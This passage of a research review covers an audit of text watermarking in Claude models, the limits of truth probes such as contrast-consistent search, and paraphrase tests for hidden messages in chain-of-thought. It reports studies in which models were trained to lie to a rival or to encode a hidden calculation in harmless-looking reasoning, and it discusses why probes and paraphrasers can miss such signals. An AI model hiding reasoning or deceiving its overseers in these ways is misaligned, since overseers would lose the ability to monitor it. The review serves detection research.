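| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.48 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

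Sonnet 5 had acquired a shift almost as large as Fable's, and it never refused. The shift's p-value of 0.016 was above the planned threshold of 0.01, so this verdict was "inconclusive" too. Among answers that copied the number exactly, the p-value was 0.0015.

The direction of the shift is even more informative than its size. The next table shows the average change in the share of kiwis for each final digit, relative to what is typical for the prefix.

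| Final digit | Fable 5.1, September | Sonnet 5, November |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| 2 | +0.27 | +0.08 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 4 | −0.07 | −0.21 |
| 5 | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| 7 | +0.16 | +0.21 |
| 8 | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| 9 | +0.10 | +0.12 |

The two models agree on the direction for all nine digits, with a correlation of 0.86. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 showed much the same pattern. A shared key would produce this result if the models tokenize the number in the same way, and Anthropic's token counts suggest that they do. Sharing is also normal practice with this kind of watermark. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* explains that models with the same tokenizer can share a watermark configuration and a detector.

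The correlation should be discounted somewhat, because Sonnet 5's faint pattern in September, before it was marked, already correlated with Fable's at 0.53. With only nine digits, this could be chance, or Claude models may share a slight native preference. The September pattern's range of 0.12 is too small to account for the later shift, but the pattern could have made the match look a little better.

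Haiku 4.5 showed no shift after Anthropic listed it as marked, which is hard to explain. By early December, Anthropic's page warned that Haiku 4.5's output may not reliably carry the watermark when a user changes the sampling settings, but the audit used the defaults. Haiku 5.5's result is easier to explain. The model chose kiwis 76% of the time, which left few cells for S to flag, but the shift still showed in the range.

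### Watermark, native preference or refusals

The table compares how well each explanation of Fable's shift fits the observations.

| Observation | Watermark | Native preference | Selection by refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable's shift vanishes when the prompt contains the compact number | Fits, if the prompt enters the history | Fits; unmarked Qwen did the same | Fits; the refusals vanished too |
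| A different set of 39 leading digits gives a different pattern | Fits | Fits poorly | Possible; 37% of requests refused |
| Sonnet 5 gains the shift after marking | Fits | Fits poorly | Does not fit; no refusals |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 show Fable's pattern | Fits, if the models share keys | Possible, if the models share a preference | Does not fit; no refusals |
| Haiku 4.5 shows no shift after marking | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits; no refusals |

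The evidence from September alone could not distinguish a watermark from a native preference. The test with different leading digits might have done so, because a watermark's preference depends on the whole context, while a native preference for certain final digits should stay the same when the leading digits change. The pattern did change, with a correlation of −0.34 to the original. But S was not significant in that run, and the plan allowed a conclusion from the correlation only if S was significant.

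The November results make a watermark more likely than a native preference, which would have had to appear in Sonnet 5 within two months, under an unchanged model name, and happen to match Fable's. Desyatirikov concludes that Fable's shift is most plausibly a watermark with keys shared across models, which seems right. The case is stronger for Sonnet 5 than for Fable, because Fable's unmarked behaviour is still unknown.

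### Why the same model is the better control

Some simple algebra shows what the before-and-after comparison adds. For each final digit, treat the measured shift as the sum of a native preference N and a watermark effect W. (Effects on shares don't add up exactly, but the approximation is good enough here.) Comparing marked Fable with unmarked Sonnet 5 gives

W + (N of Fable − N of Sonnet 5).

The term in brackets can be large, and adding more siblings doesn't remove it, because every sibling has its own preferences. Comparing Sonnet 5 with itself gives

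W + (N in November − N in September).

Here the bracketed term is zero if Anthropic changed only the watermark. An investigator now has to assume only that one model's preferences stayed the same for two months, rather than that two models have the same preferences.

That assumption could still be false. Anthropic doesn't say on its page when it began marking Sonnet 5 or whether it changed anything else about how it runs the model. Seeing the shift disappear when the watermark is switched off again would be better evidence, and so would comparing marked and unmarked answers collected at the same time. Nemecek and colleagues ask providers to release such matched outputs, mainly to settle whether watermarks harm quality, but the outputs would be just as useful for attribution.

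Outsiders can hardly repeat the comparison on Claude now, because Anthropic's table lists every model in it as watermarked. Some older models may lose the watermark when their sampling settings are changed, which could give outsiders a rough way to turn it off, but they still wouldn't know whether any single answer was watermarked.

### Eight checks for a presence test

Desyatirikov turned the audit's failures into a checklist for anyone testing a commercial model. It applies to positive and negative results alike:

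1. **Test the exact procedure on a model with a known watermark.** The forty-digit prompt and the scoring method had each worked separately, but at first nobody had shown that the combination could detect a watermark that remembers the prompt.
2. **Use controls from the same model family.** Qwen gave no hint that Claude would avoid repeating a fruit.
3. **Check that the choice is uncertain within each cell.** One list of fruits looked balanced overall, yet in a typical cell Fable gave the same answer 80% of the time.
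4. **Measure the context in tokens.** Qwen reads each digit as one token, while Claude seems to group them in threes and to treat the space before the fruit as a separate token. A watermark with a context of one token would see only that space, and the test would miss it.
5. **State what the test assumes about the deployment,** including stable keys, the length of the context and the treatment of the prompt.
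6. **Look for patterns in the missing answers.** Formatting can cause the same trouble as refusals. In about a third of its answers, Haiku 5.5 wrote "Wait" and then revised its reply, and the analysis had to discard these.
7. **Make sure that the prompt doesn't reveal the comparison.** The two-line test failed because asking for "the same digit" changed the answer by itself. A possible repair, so far untested, is to let the model choose the first digit and sort the answers afterwards.
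8. **Inspect every context separately.** When Desyatirikov varied three digits near the start of the number, the string 111 accounted for most of the resulting shift.

The second item now looks insufficient. Controls from the same family revealed the fault in the two-line test but could not show what caused Fable's shift. When a provider is about to start watermarking a model, an auditor should collect answers from the model beforehand.

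### What Anthropic's detector could settle

Anthropic's own detector could show whether text from Fable carries the watermark, which no experiment in the audit establishes directly. The detector might need longer text than the audit's answers, which are only about 20 tokens long and are mostly copied digits. The European Commission's code of practice exempts "very short text" from watermarking, so a model could leave such answers unmarked and still comply.

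Even a positive result would not prove that the watermark caused the preference for kiwis, as Desyatirikov points out, because a watermarked model can also have native preferences. Anthropic could test this more directly by using the key to calculate which of the four fruits the watermark favours for each final digit, then comparing these predictions with the observed shares. If the predictions matched under the real key but not under wrong keys, there would be little doubt that the watermark caused the preference.

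As of early December 2026, Anthropic offers text detection only as a private preview. Eligible organisations include regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Selected companies can also use it to check their own Claude output. Anyone else can register interest, and Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

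The European Commission's code permits this restriction on the grounds that watermark detection in ordinary text is less reliable and may mislead the public. The restriction must end once better methods become standard. Until then, signatories must give access to verified experts with a legitimate need. Independent researchers can make unlimited requests for free, which matters for an audit with thousands of answers. Users can also download digitally signed, timestamped results, which would make it easier to prove when an auditor obtained them.

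However, the code refers to making detection available in the European Union, and Desyatirikov works at ITMO University in St Petersburg. The preview was not open to the audit in September, and a request for access has so far led to no published result.

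## Consistency and paraphrase tests of probes

Unlike a watermark detector, a probe that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true can't be checked against a key. Researchers can compare its output with known answers, but they most want such probes for questions that nobody can answer, or for models whose outputs may conceal information in their activations. Some have therefore trained probes without labels, by requiring their outputs to be logically consistent. Others train a probe on known answers, then test whether its output changes when the questions are reworded.

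### Training a probe to be consistent

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on yes-or-no questions without using any of the answers. It relies on a rule that truth obeys, namely that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct. They expected few other features in a model to obey it. The method has four steps:

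1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both texts.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This removes the obvious difference between the two endings.
4. Train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

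Training makes a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For each question, the loss is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would also make this term zero, so the confidence term penalises the smaller of the two probabilities. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

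The probe answers "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. A probe that swapped true and false throughout could be just as consistent, so Burns and colleagues scored the answers both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' output probabilities gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with the correct answers gave 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less between prompt wordings, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the output probabilities. Part of that stability came from training CCS on all the wordings and subtracting a separate average for each.

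A more demanding test put wrongly answered questions before each prompt to push the model toward continuing the pattern. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is good evidence that the probe wasn't just detecting the answer the model was about to give. It is weaker evidence that the probe was detecting truth, because the wrong examples would leave many other features of a question unchanged too.

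### Why any yes-or-no feature satisfies the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss doesn't single out truth. The proof uses a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, where h can represent any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, and is 1 if the question has that feature and 0 if it doesn't.

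- If h = 1, the loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0.
- If h = 0, the loss is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0.

No probe can have a lower loss than this one, which reports the letter z and ignores the truth. (A real CCS probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but it can come very close.)

A second theorem shows that any trained probe, even an imperfect one, can be turned into a probe that follows any other feature. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from that feature, the new probe replaces both probabilities with 1 minus their value. The two probes have the same loss if the loss function treats high and low probabilities alike, as the corrected version in the proof does.

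If a probe has been trained to be consistent, its consistency is not evidence that it has found truth. A probe that had found the letter z instead would be just as consistent, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1. Consistency on new questions shows that the probe has learned something that generalises, but a probe for the letter z would generalise too. If paraphrases were added to the training, stability under paraphrase would also stop being evidence of truth, because the readout would become stable whichever feature it followed.

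The accuracy figures are evidence that the probe found something related to the correct answers, because the loss never used those answers. A probe that followed an unrelated feature would be right about half the time, and CCS did much better. But measuring accuracy requires the labels that CCS was meant to do without.

### Distractor words and stated opinions

The theorems show that misleading probes exist but leave open whether training will find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods identified the sentiment well without the added words, but accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the words were included. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their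 random starting weights, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included a statement that someone called Alice thought the review was positive, or negative, regardless of the review's content. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may simply have detected whether the two mentions of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matched.

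They then removed the stated opinion. The prompt contained worked examples in which Alice classified texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she misclassified because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. This result may not generalize, because Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, couldn't reproduce it on three other models, where CCS remained accurate.

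CCS also agreed with principal component analysis (PCA) more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most and does not use the consistency rule. An analysis by Emmons, which Farquhar and colleagues cite, found PCA 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. The rule seems to contribute little, and both methods mostly find the most prominent difference between the paired texts. That difference may be truth, as the accuracy on ordinary prompts suggests, but the method does not ensure that it is.

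### Linear probes and cluster normalisation

One reply is that the theorems let a probe be any function of the question, while a real CCS probe is linear. It can follow only features that the activations represent linearly, and truth may be one of few such features. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the proof and practice. Linearity may not restrict the probe much on the training questions, since a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of them if each activation has many more dimensions than there are questions. It matters more on new questions, where the probe needs a feature that the model represents in the same way each time.

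That still leaves many other features the probe could find. A linear probe could read both the added words and Alice's opinion, and Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps predict what those people write. A person's beliefs can obey the same logical rules as the truth, so adding more rules to the loss may not exclude them.

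Other researchers have tried to remove the distractors before training. Laurito and colleagues explain that "Banana" can mislead CCS, even though it appears in both texts of a pair and should cancel out, because models also represent combinations of features. Suppose one activation is +1 when "positive" appears with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. It then changes sign between the two texts of every pair, which is the pattern that lowers the loss. Subtracting the overall average doesn't help, because that average is zero.

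Their repair, cluster normalisation, changes how the averages are taken:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. This cancels the difference between true and false and leaves what the texts share, such as "Banana".
2. Group similar averages with a clustering algorithm.
3. Subtract averages separately within each group. In the "Banana" group, the activation in the example is +1 for every "positive" text, so it becomes zero.
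4. Train the probe as before.

In Mistral 7B with distractor words, this raised the average accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to about 0.77 and of the PCA method from 0.51 to 0.81. A probe trained with labels reached 0.94. The repair helps against distractors that clustering can find, but Laurito and colleagues say it doesn't separate what a model knows from what it simulates someone else knowing.

More recent results for CCS vary widely between models. *The Confidence Manifold* tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. CCS had an AUC of 0.54 on the smallest GPT-2, 0.80 on Qwen2 7B and 0.85 on Mistral 7B. Probes trained with labels reached 0.80, 0.94 and 0.92 on the same models. So CCS can find a direction related to truth in some models, but researchers need labels to tell when it has.

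### Three paraphrase tests with different results

Stability under paraphrase is more informative when the probe wasn't trained on the paraphrases. Two recent studies tested probes this way, and a third trained new probes on the altered text. Their results seem to conflict.

*The Confidence Manifold* reports that a Qwen2 7B probe had an AUC of 0.926 when stock phrases preceded the answers, compared with 0.998 on its training data. The paper describes the gap as a modest loss from paraphrasing, but the test also used new questions. On new questions in their original wording, probes on the same model scored between about 0.91 and 0.94, depending on the set-up, so the stock phrases may not have lowered the score at all.

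*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* tested whether a probe could use activations to tell apart two copies of the same model, one fine-tuned (trained further) on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. The experiment covered five models. The paraphrases replaced words, changed the sentence structure, or translated the question into another language and back, with 106 questions for each type. All three types reduced the probe's AUC to near chance.

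For four of the five models, however, probes trained on the original questions scored at least 0.99 on exam questions about subjects such as biology and mathematics. It would be surprising if probes that work on entirely new questions failed when a few words were changed.

A possible reason, disclosed in the paper, is that the copies in the paraphrase test may have had different fine-tuning settings from those in the main experiment, because the original computing environment was lost. In a control, probes could also distinguish two copies fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty, with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00, so fine-tuning itself leaves detectable traces. A probe that relied on such traces might fail on a new pair of copies even with the original wording. Scoring the original questions on the new copies would show whether this happened, but the paper compares the paraphrase results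 with the main experiment instead.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation to true and false statements, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from Star Wars, negated the statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained a new probe for each altered dataset, so they were testing whether a probe could still learn to separate true from false statements, not whether an existing probe still worked. They measured how unusual the altered text was by its perplexity, which is high when a model gives the words a low probability.

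On unaltered simple statements, the AUC for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was at least 0.96. It fell as perplexity rose, as it did on three harder datasets. Translation lowered the AUC more than its small effect on perplexity would predict. The AUC fell most steeply for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and barely fell for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, so larger models weren't more robust.

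| Study | Change in wording | Probe | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Confidence Manifold* | Stock phrase before the answer | Fixed | About 0.91 to 0.94 on new questions | 0.926 |
| Haller and colleagues | Typos, punctuation, word order, negation, translation | Retrained for each change | At least 0.96 on simple statements | Falls as the text becomes more unusual |
| *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* | Synonyms, new structure, translation and back | Fixed | At least 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.59 |

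How much the paraphrase changes the wording probably explains part of the difference. Adding a stock phrase leaves every word of the answer in place, so a probe that relied on those words would still pass. But the studies also differ in what the probe separates and whether it was retrained, and the lowest scores may come from mismatched copies of the models. A cleaner comparison would use the same model and probe throughout, and score the same new questions in their original wording, with stock phrases, with synonyms and after translation.

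Haller and colleagues conclude that knowledge in language models depends on a superficial resemblance to the training data. Some of their changes to the statements may also have removed the signal. If typos garble a city's name, a model may be unable to identify which city the statement is about, and machine translation can alter a fact. Haller and colleagues say they didn't test natural paraphrases because these are hard to generate reliably.

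Retraining can show whether a fixed probe failed because the information disappeared or because it moved to a different direction. Earlier researchers had found that fixed probes failed on negated statements, but Haller and colleagues found that negation did not harm a retrained probe. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. The directions learned from the two datasets were almost perpendicular. A probe's failure on changed inputs is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the signal.

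### Rewording the prompts that define a probe

An investigator can also reword the prompts used to build the probe. Several groups have looked for a direction in activations that shows whether a model detects that it is being tested. They average the activations for prompts that announce an evaluation, subtract the average for prompts that resemble ordinary use, and measure how well the resulting direction separates other cases. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and built a direction from each of the 36 pairs, keeping the tasks the same.

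Within one combination, the direction barely depended on the tasks. Directions built from different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A single task was enough to reach 0.9925. Between different combinations, the similarity was only 0.37. An investigator who varied only the tasks would find near-perfect stability, but most of it would come from the shared wording.

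The choice of wording could even reverse a conclusion. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82 with three different combinations of prompts. All three used the same words to announce the evaluation and differed only in the ordinary prompts. Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher, and both results lie within the range Noël found. Four models are very few for a correlation, but random variation among the test items doesn't explain the reversals, since each combination gave similar trends on separate halves of the items.

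Noël also estimated how reliably such scores rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one wording, the reliability was 0.018. An unlimited number of test items would raise it only to 0.021, while an unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.541. A thousand items that share one wording also share its bias, which is the same problem as with twenty correlated rewordings.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

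Even a wide range of rewordings can't separate two explanations that agree on every case the investigator tests. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrated this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which the model receives a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
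| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an investigator trains a truth probe on conversations with allies, where the model is expected to be honest. The true answer and the prescribed answer are the same in these conversations, so the labels fit both. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Paraphrasing the ally's question or adding noise to the activations doesn't remove the aliasing. A readout that stays correct under these perturbations is equally likely whether the probe tracks the truth or the prescribed answer, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1 however many perturbations the investigator tries.

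Conversations with rivals can separate the truth from the prescribed answer, because the two labels are opposite in those conversations. A probe with an AUC of *a* for the truth therefore has an AUC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used rewards to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model until it lied to rivals in every trial tested. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUC for truth of 0.006 on rivals, averaged over three training runs, while its AUC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. A new probe trained on both allies and rivals recovered the truth from the same activations with an AUC of 1.000, so the first probe's low AUC for truth does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

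The new probe had an advantage because it was trained on about 700 examples instead of 350, including some labelled conversations with rivals. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In another version, a Gemma model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model reliably deceived rivals in that version.

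Training only on allies doesn't always produce a probe for the prescribed answer. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and the ally-trained probes for these models had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The labels are consistent with a probe for either the prescribed answer or truth, and testing on more allies can't show which one training produced.

Retraining a probe for every wording makes the results harder to interpret, because the probe changes along with the wording. Jayabahu gave a Llama model 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. When a new probe was trained on allies for each variant, the AUC for truth on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on a reference wording stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant, both probes were perfect on allies, but on rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986.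 The wide range under retraining therefore came largely from changes in the probe. A fixed probe can also do worse than retrained ones. One that had learned the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

Jayabahu recommends training probes on honest and deceptive cases together and reporting results for fixed and retrained probes side by side. This requires labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that hasn't yet been caught deceiving.

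### Whether stability indicates honesty

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that models' honest answers were more stable than their deceptive ones. In one of the paper's dilemmas, a manager praises the user for a colleague's work, and the model recommends either correcting the manager or accepting the praise. Yuan and colleagues reworded the dilemmas, regenerated the model's reasoning, or added noise to its activations. Under all three perturbations, deceptive recommendations changed to honest ones more often than the reverse. If this held generally, stability might help to identify honest answers.

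Much of this asymmetry arises because honest answers are more common than deceptive ones. Suppose a model answers each dilemma twice under the same conditions. It should switch from honest to deceptive about as often as from deceptive to honest, because the order of the two attempts is arbitrary. If 80 of 100 first answers are honest and 4 of those change, about 4 of the 20 deceptive answers should change as well. Honest answers then change 5% of the time and deceptive answers 20%, even if the two kinds differ only in frequency.

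Models in the study chose honesty about 80% of the time when answering immediately, and more often after reasoning. Repeated sampling alone would therefore produce a ratio of at least four to one. The same argument applies to paraphrases if the original wording is one of many equivalent ones. It doesn't fit activation noise exactly, but noise that alters the reasoning may act much like a new sample.

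Another experiment avoids this problem. Yuan and colleagues took pairs of reasoning texts that led to the same recommendation and moved gradually from the activation at the end of one to that of the other. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the probability of the shared answer dropped below 50% along 31 of 192 paths between deceptive answers, but on none of the 192 between honest ones. A Qwen model showed no such drops without noise, and with the strongest noise the difference was small (28 paths against 20). These results support a difference in stability between honest and deceptive answers in the Gemma model, but not yet a general rule.

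Stability would be a poor test of honesty even if deceptive answers did change more often than honest ones. Suppose that 1,000 dilemmas produce 800 honest and 200 deceptive answers, and that 5% of the honest answers and 20% of the deceptive ones change. The stable answers then include 760 honest and 160 deceptive ones, so a stable answer is honest 83% of the time, up from 80% before the test. A changed answer would be more informative, since only half of the changed answers were originally honest.

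The labels also limit what the experiment shows about lying, because a model that recommends accepting undeserved praise may be giving sincere advice. The paraphrases also sometimes swapped the order of the two options. Because the models tended to prefer the last option, some of the changes may reflect order rather than wording.

Training can also make deception stable. Jayabahu's Gemma model answered falsely in every trial with a rival, so its lies were as consistent as its truthful answers to allies. Ordinary mistakes can be stable too, since some false answers stayed the same across all sixteen samples that Tan and colleagues took.

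### Control tasks for memorising probes

A probe can also give stable readouts because it has memorised words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed the random-label check for this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared.

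They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the larger network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising. Its answers on the control task would also rarely change when the rest of the sentence is reworded, because each word keeps the same random label in every sentence, even though the label means nothing.

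Selectivity can also change comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to recognise individual words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task because real words can change their part of speech, as "love" does, while a word in the control task always keeps the same label. Memorising is therefore the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on parts of speech, which would make it the least selective method in the paper.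 Another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. This conflict casts doubt on the assumption that only the probe, and not the model, can help learn random labels.

Shuffling labels also can't reveal every kind of false signal. In the fine-tuning experiment, probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.495 and 0.500, as they should. Only a different control, which used copies fine-tuned on unrelated data, revealed the trace that fine-tuning leaves. For probes of evaluation awareness, Noël scored directions that carried no information about evaluation and found that they still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. The test prompts were mostly multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones were real user requests, so format alone could separate them. Picking the best layer for each direction can raise such scores further.

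### Information a probe can read and information a model uses

A probe that passes these controls may still read information that the model never uses. Deleting the direction and then checking only the probe can't rule this out. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that deleting its truth direction reduced the AUC to about 0.5 in all five models tested. This shows that a linear probe needs that direction, but not whether the models' answers changed.

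Pushing the activations along the direction while the model writes is a better test. In Qwen2 7B, going from the strongest push towards errors to the strongest push towards correct answers lowered the error rate from 61% to 52%. Pushing along random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. In five other models, the effect was between 2.8 and 10.0 points. The direction seems to influence what the models write, although the scoring was crude, since it counted words shared with reference answers. The equivalent experiment on the fine-tuned copies was inconclusive, because pushes strong enough to have an effect often made the text repetitive or meaningless.

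The probe that predicts the truth most accurately may use a direction that has less influence on the model's answers than another probe's direction. At layer 32 of a Gemma model that Jayabahu had instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both allies and rivals predicted the truth better than one trained only on allies. But in rival trials where the bit was 1, pushing along its direction moved the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%, while pushing along the ally-trained direction moved it between 16% and 93%. Even a large effect doesn't prove that the model uses the truth to produce its answers, because the same push on every trial could favour the answer "1".

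If a probe's readout is stable under suitable paraphrases and the controls are good, this can support the claim that the information is present in the model's activations. Paraphrase tests can't show whether the model relies on that information, because they measure only the probe's readout. Showing reliance requires intervening to change the information and then measuring the model's behaviour.

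## Detecting hidden messages by rewriting the text

As noted earlier, a model might pass hidden information to itself in the reasoning it writes before answering. The paraphrase test looks for such information in three steps:

1. A model writes its reasoning for a set of tasks with known answers.
2. A second model rewrites the reasoning, keeping the meaning and changing the wording.
3. The first model answers from the rewritten reasoning, and the investigator compares its accuracy with what it achieved on the original.

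Here, a drop in accuracy is evidence of a hidden signal, and stable accuracy is evidence against one. But accuracy may also remain stable because the paraphrase kept whatever carried the hidden content, such as the choice of which facts to mention, or because the model worked out the answer internally and never used the text. The table shows how further comparisons can distinguish these cases from one where nothing was hidden.

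| Why accuracy survived | Delete the reasoning | Insert a mistake | Show the reasoning to a reader without the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing was hidden | Accuracy falls | The answer follows the mistake | It helps this reader as much as the model |
| The paraphrase kept the hidden content | Accuracy falls | The answer may ignore the mistake | It helps this reader less |
| The computation was never in the text | Accuracy stays the same | The answer stays the same | It may help this reader, but the model gains nothing |

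Deleting the reasoning tests whether the model needed the text, but not whether the useful part was visible or hidden. Telling these apart requires either a reader who doesn't know the code or a planted message of the same kind, to check that the paraphraser removes it.

### Early tests of written reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023) ran the paraphrase test on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They reworded only the beginning of the reasoning and let the tested model write the rest, because the last steps usually state the answer. They hid the question from the rewriting model so that it wouldn't steer the text towards a correct answer. Accuracy barely changed on almost all the question sets.

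The strength of this evidence depends on the task. On algebra problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. The model was using the text, so its stable accuracy under paraphrasing is good evidence that the gain didn't depend on the exact wording. On easy science questions, the model scored 96% with or without reasoning, so paraphrasing could hardly have lowered the score, whatever the text contained. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which brought no improvement, so the model wasn't just benefiting from the extra computation that more tokens allow.

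In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) planted a hidden signal by training GPT-3.5 Turbo to give political answers that matched the user's views, which the model could infer only through an intermediate calculation. Without any written reasoning, 54% of its answers matched. When the model learned to hide the result of the calculation in harmless-looking text, 80% matched. Similar text that carried no information gave no improvement, so the hidden content was responsible. In two of the six training runs, the model failed to learn this encoding.

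They then measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing, using hand-built schemes designed to be stronger than anything they expected from models at the time. After GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewritten the text, almost every scheme carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte. That would make a long hidden calculation very difficult, but it is less reassuring for a single yes-or-no decision, which needs only one bit.

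Roger and Greenblatt also explain why a paraphraser may fail against a much stronger model. The paraphraser has to be too weak to read the hidden message and preserve it, but a weak model may not know which details it can safely change. In computer code, for example, it may not know whether it can swap two steps.

### Training on paraphrased reasoning

A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because rewritten reasoning may just distract the model. In an exploratory experiment, asking a Claude model to divide its reasoning into blocks lowered its accuracy on maths problems by 7%, even without paraphrasing.

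In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025), Roger avoided this problem by training new models on the reasoning. He collected 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then trained one copy of the underlying base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. Each copy wrote its own reasoning in the style it had learned, and the two were almost equally accurate on new problems. The reasoning did matter, because copies trained to answer without it, or after counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly.

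A reader of the post asked how Roger could distinguish a paraphrase that failed to remove hidden content from text that had none. Roger replied that the paraphrases had visibly standardised and varied the style, and that he would be very surprised if they had removed less than 20% of any code in the wording. If they removed at least 20%, the code would contribute at most about five times the observed difference, or roughly 7 percentage points, while reasoning as a whole contributed more than 50. This useful bound rests on his guess of 20% and on the assumption that accuracy falls in proportion to the amount removed, which he calls a rough sketch. It also doesn't cover messages carried by the meaning, since a faithful paraphrase might remove none of those.

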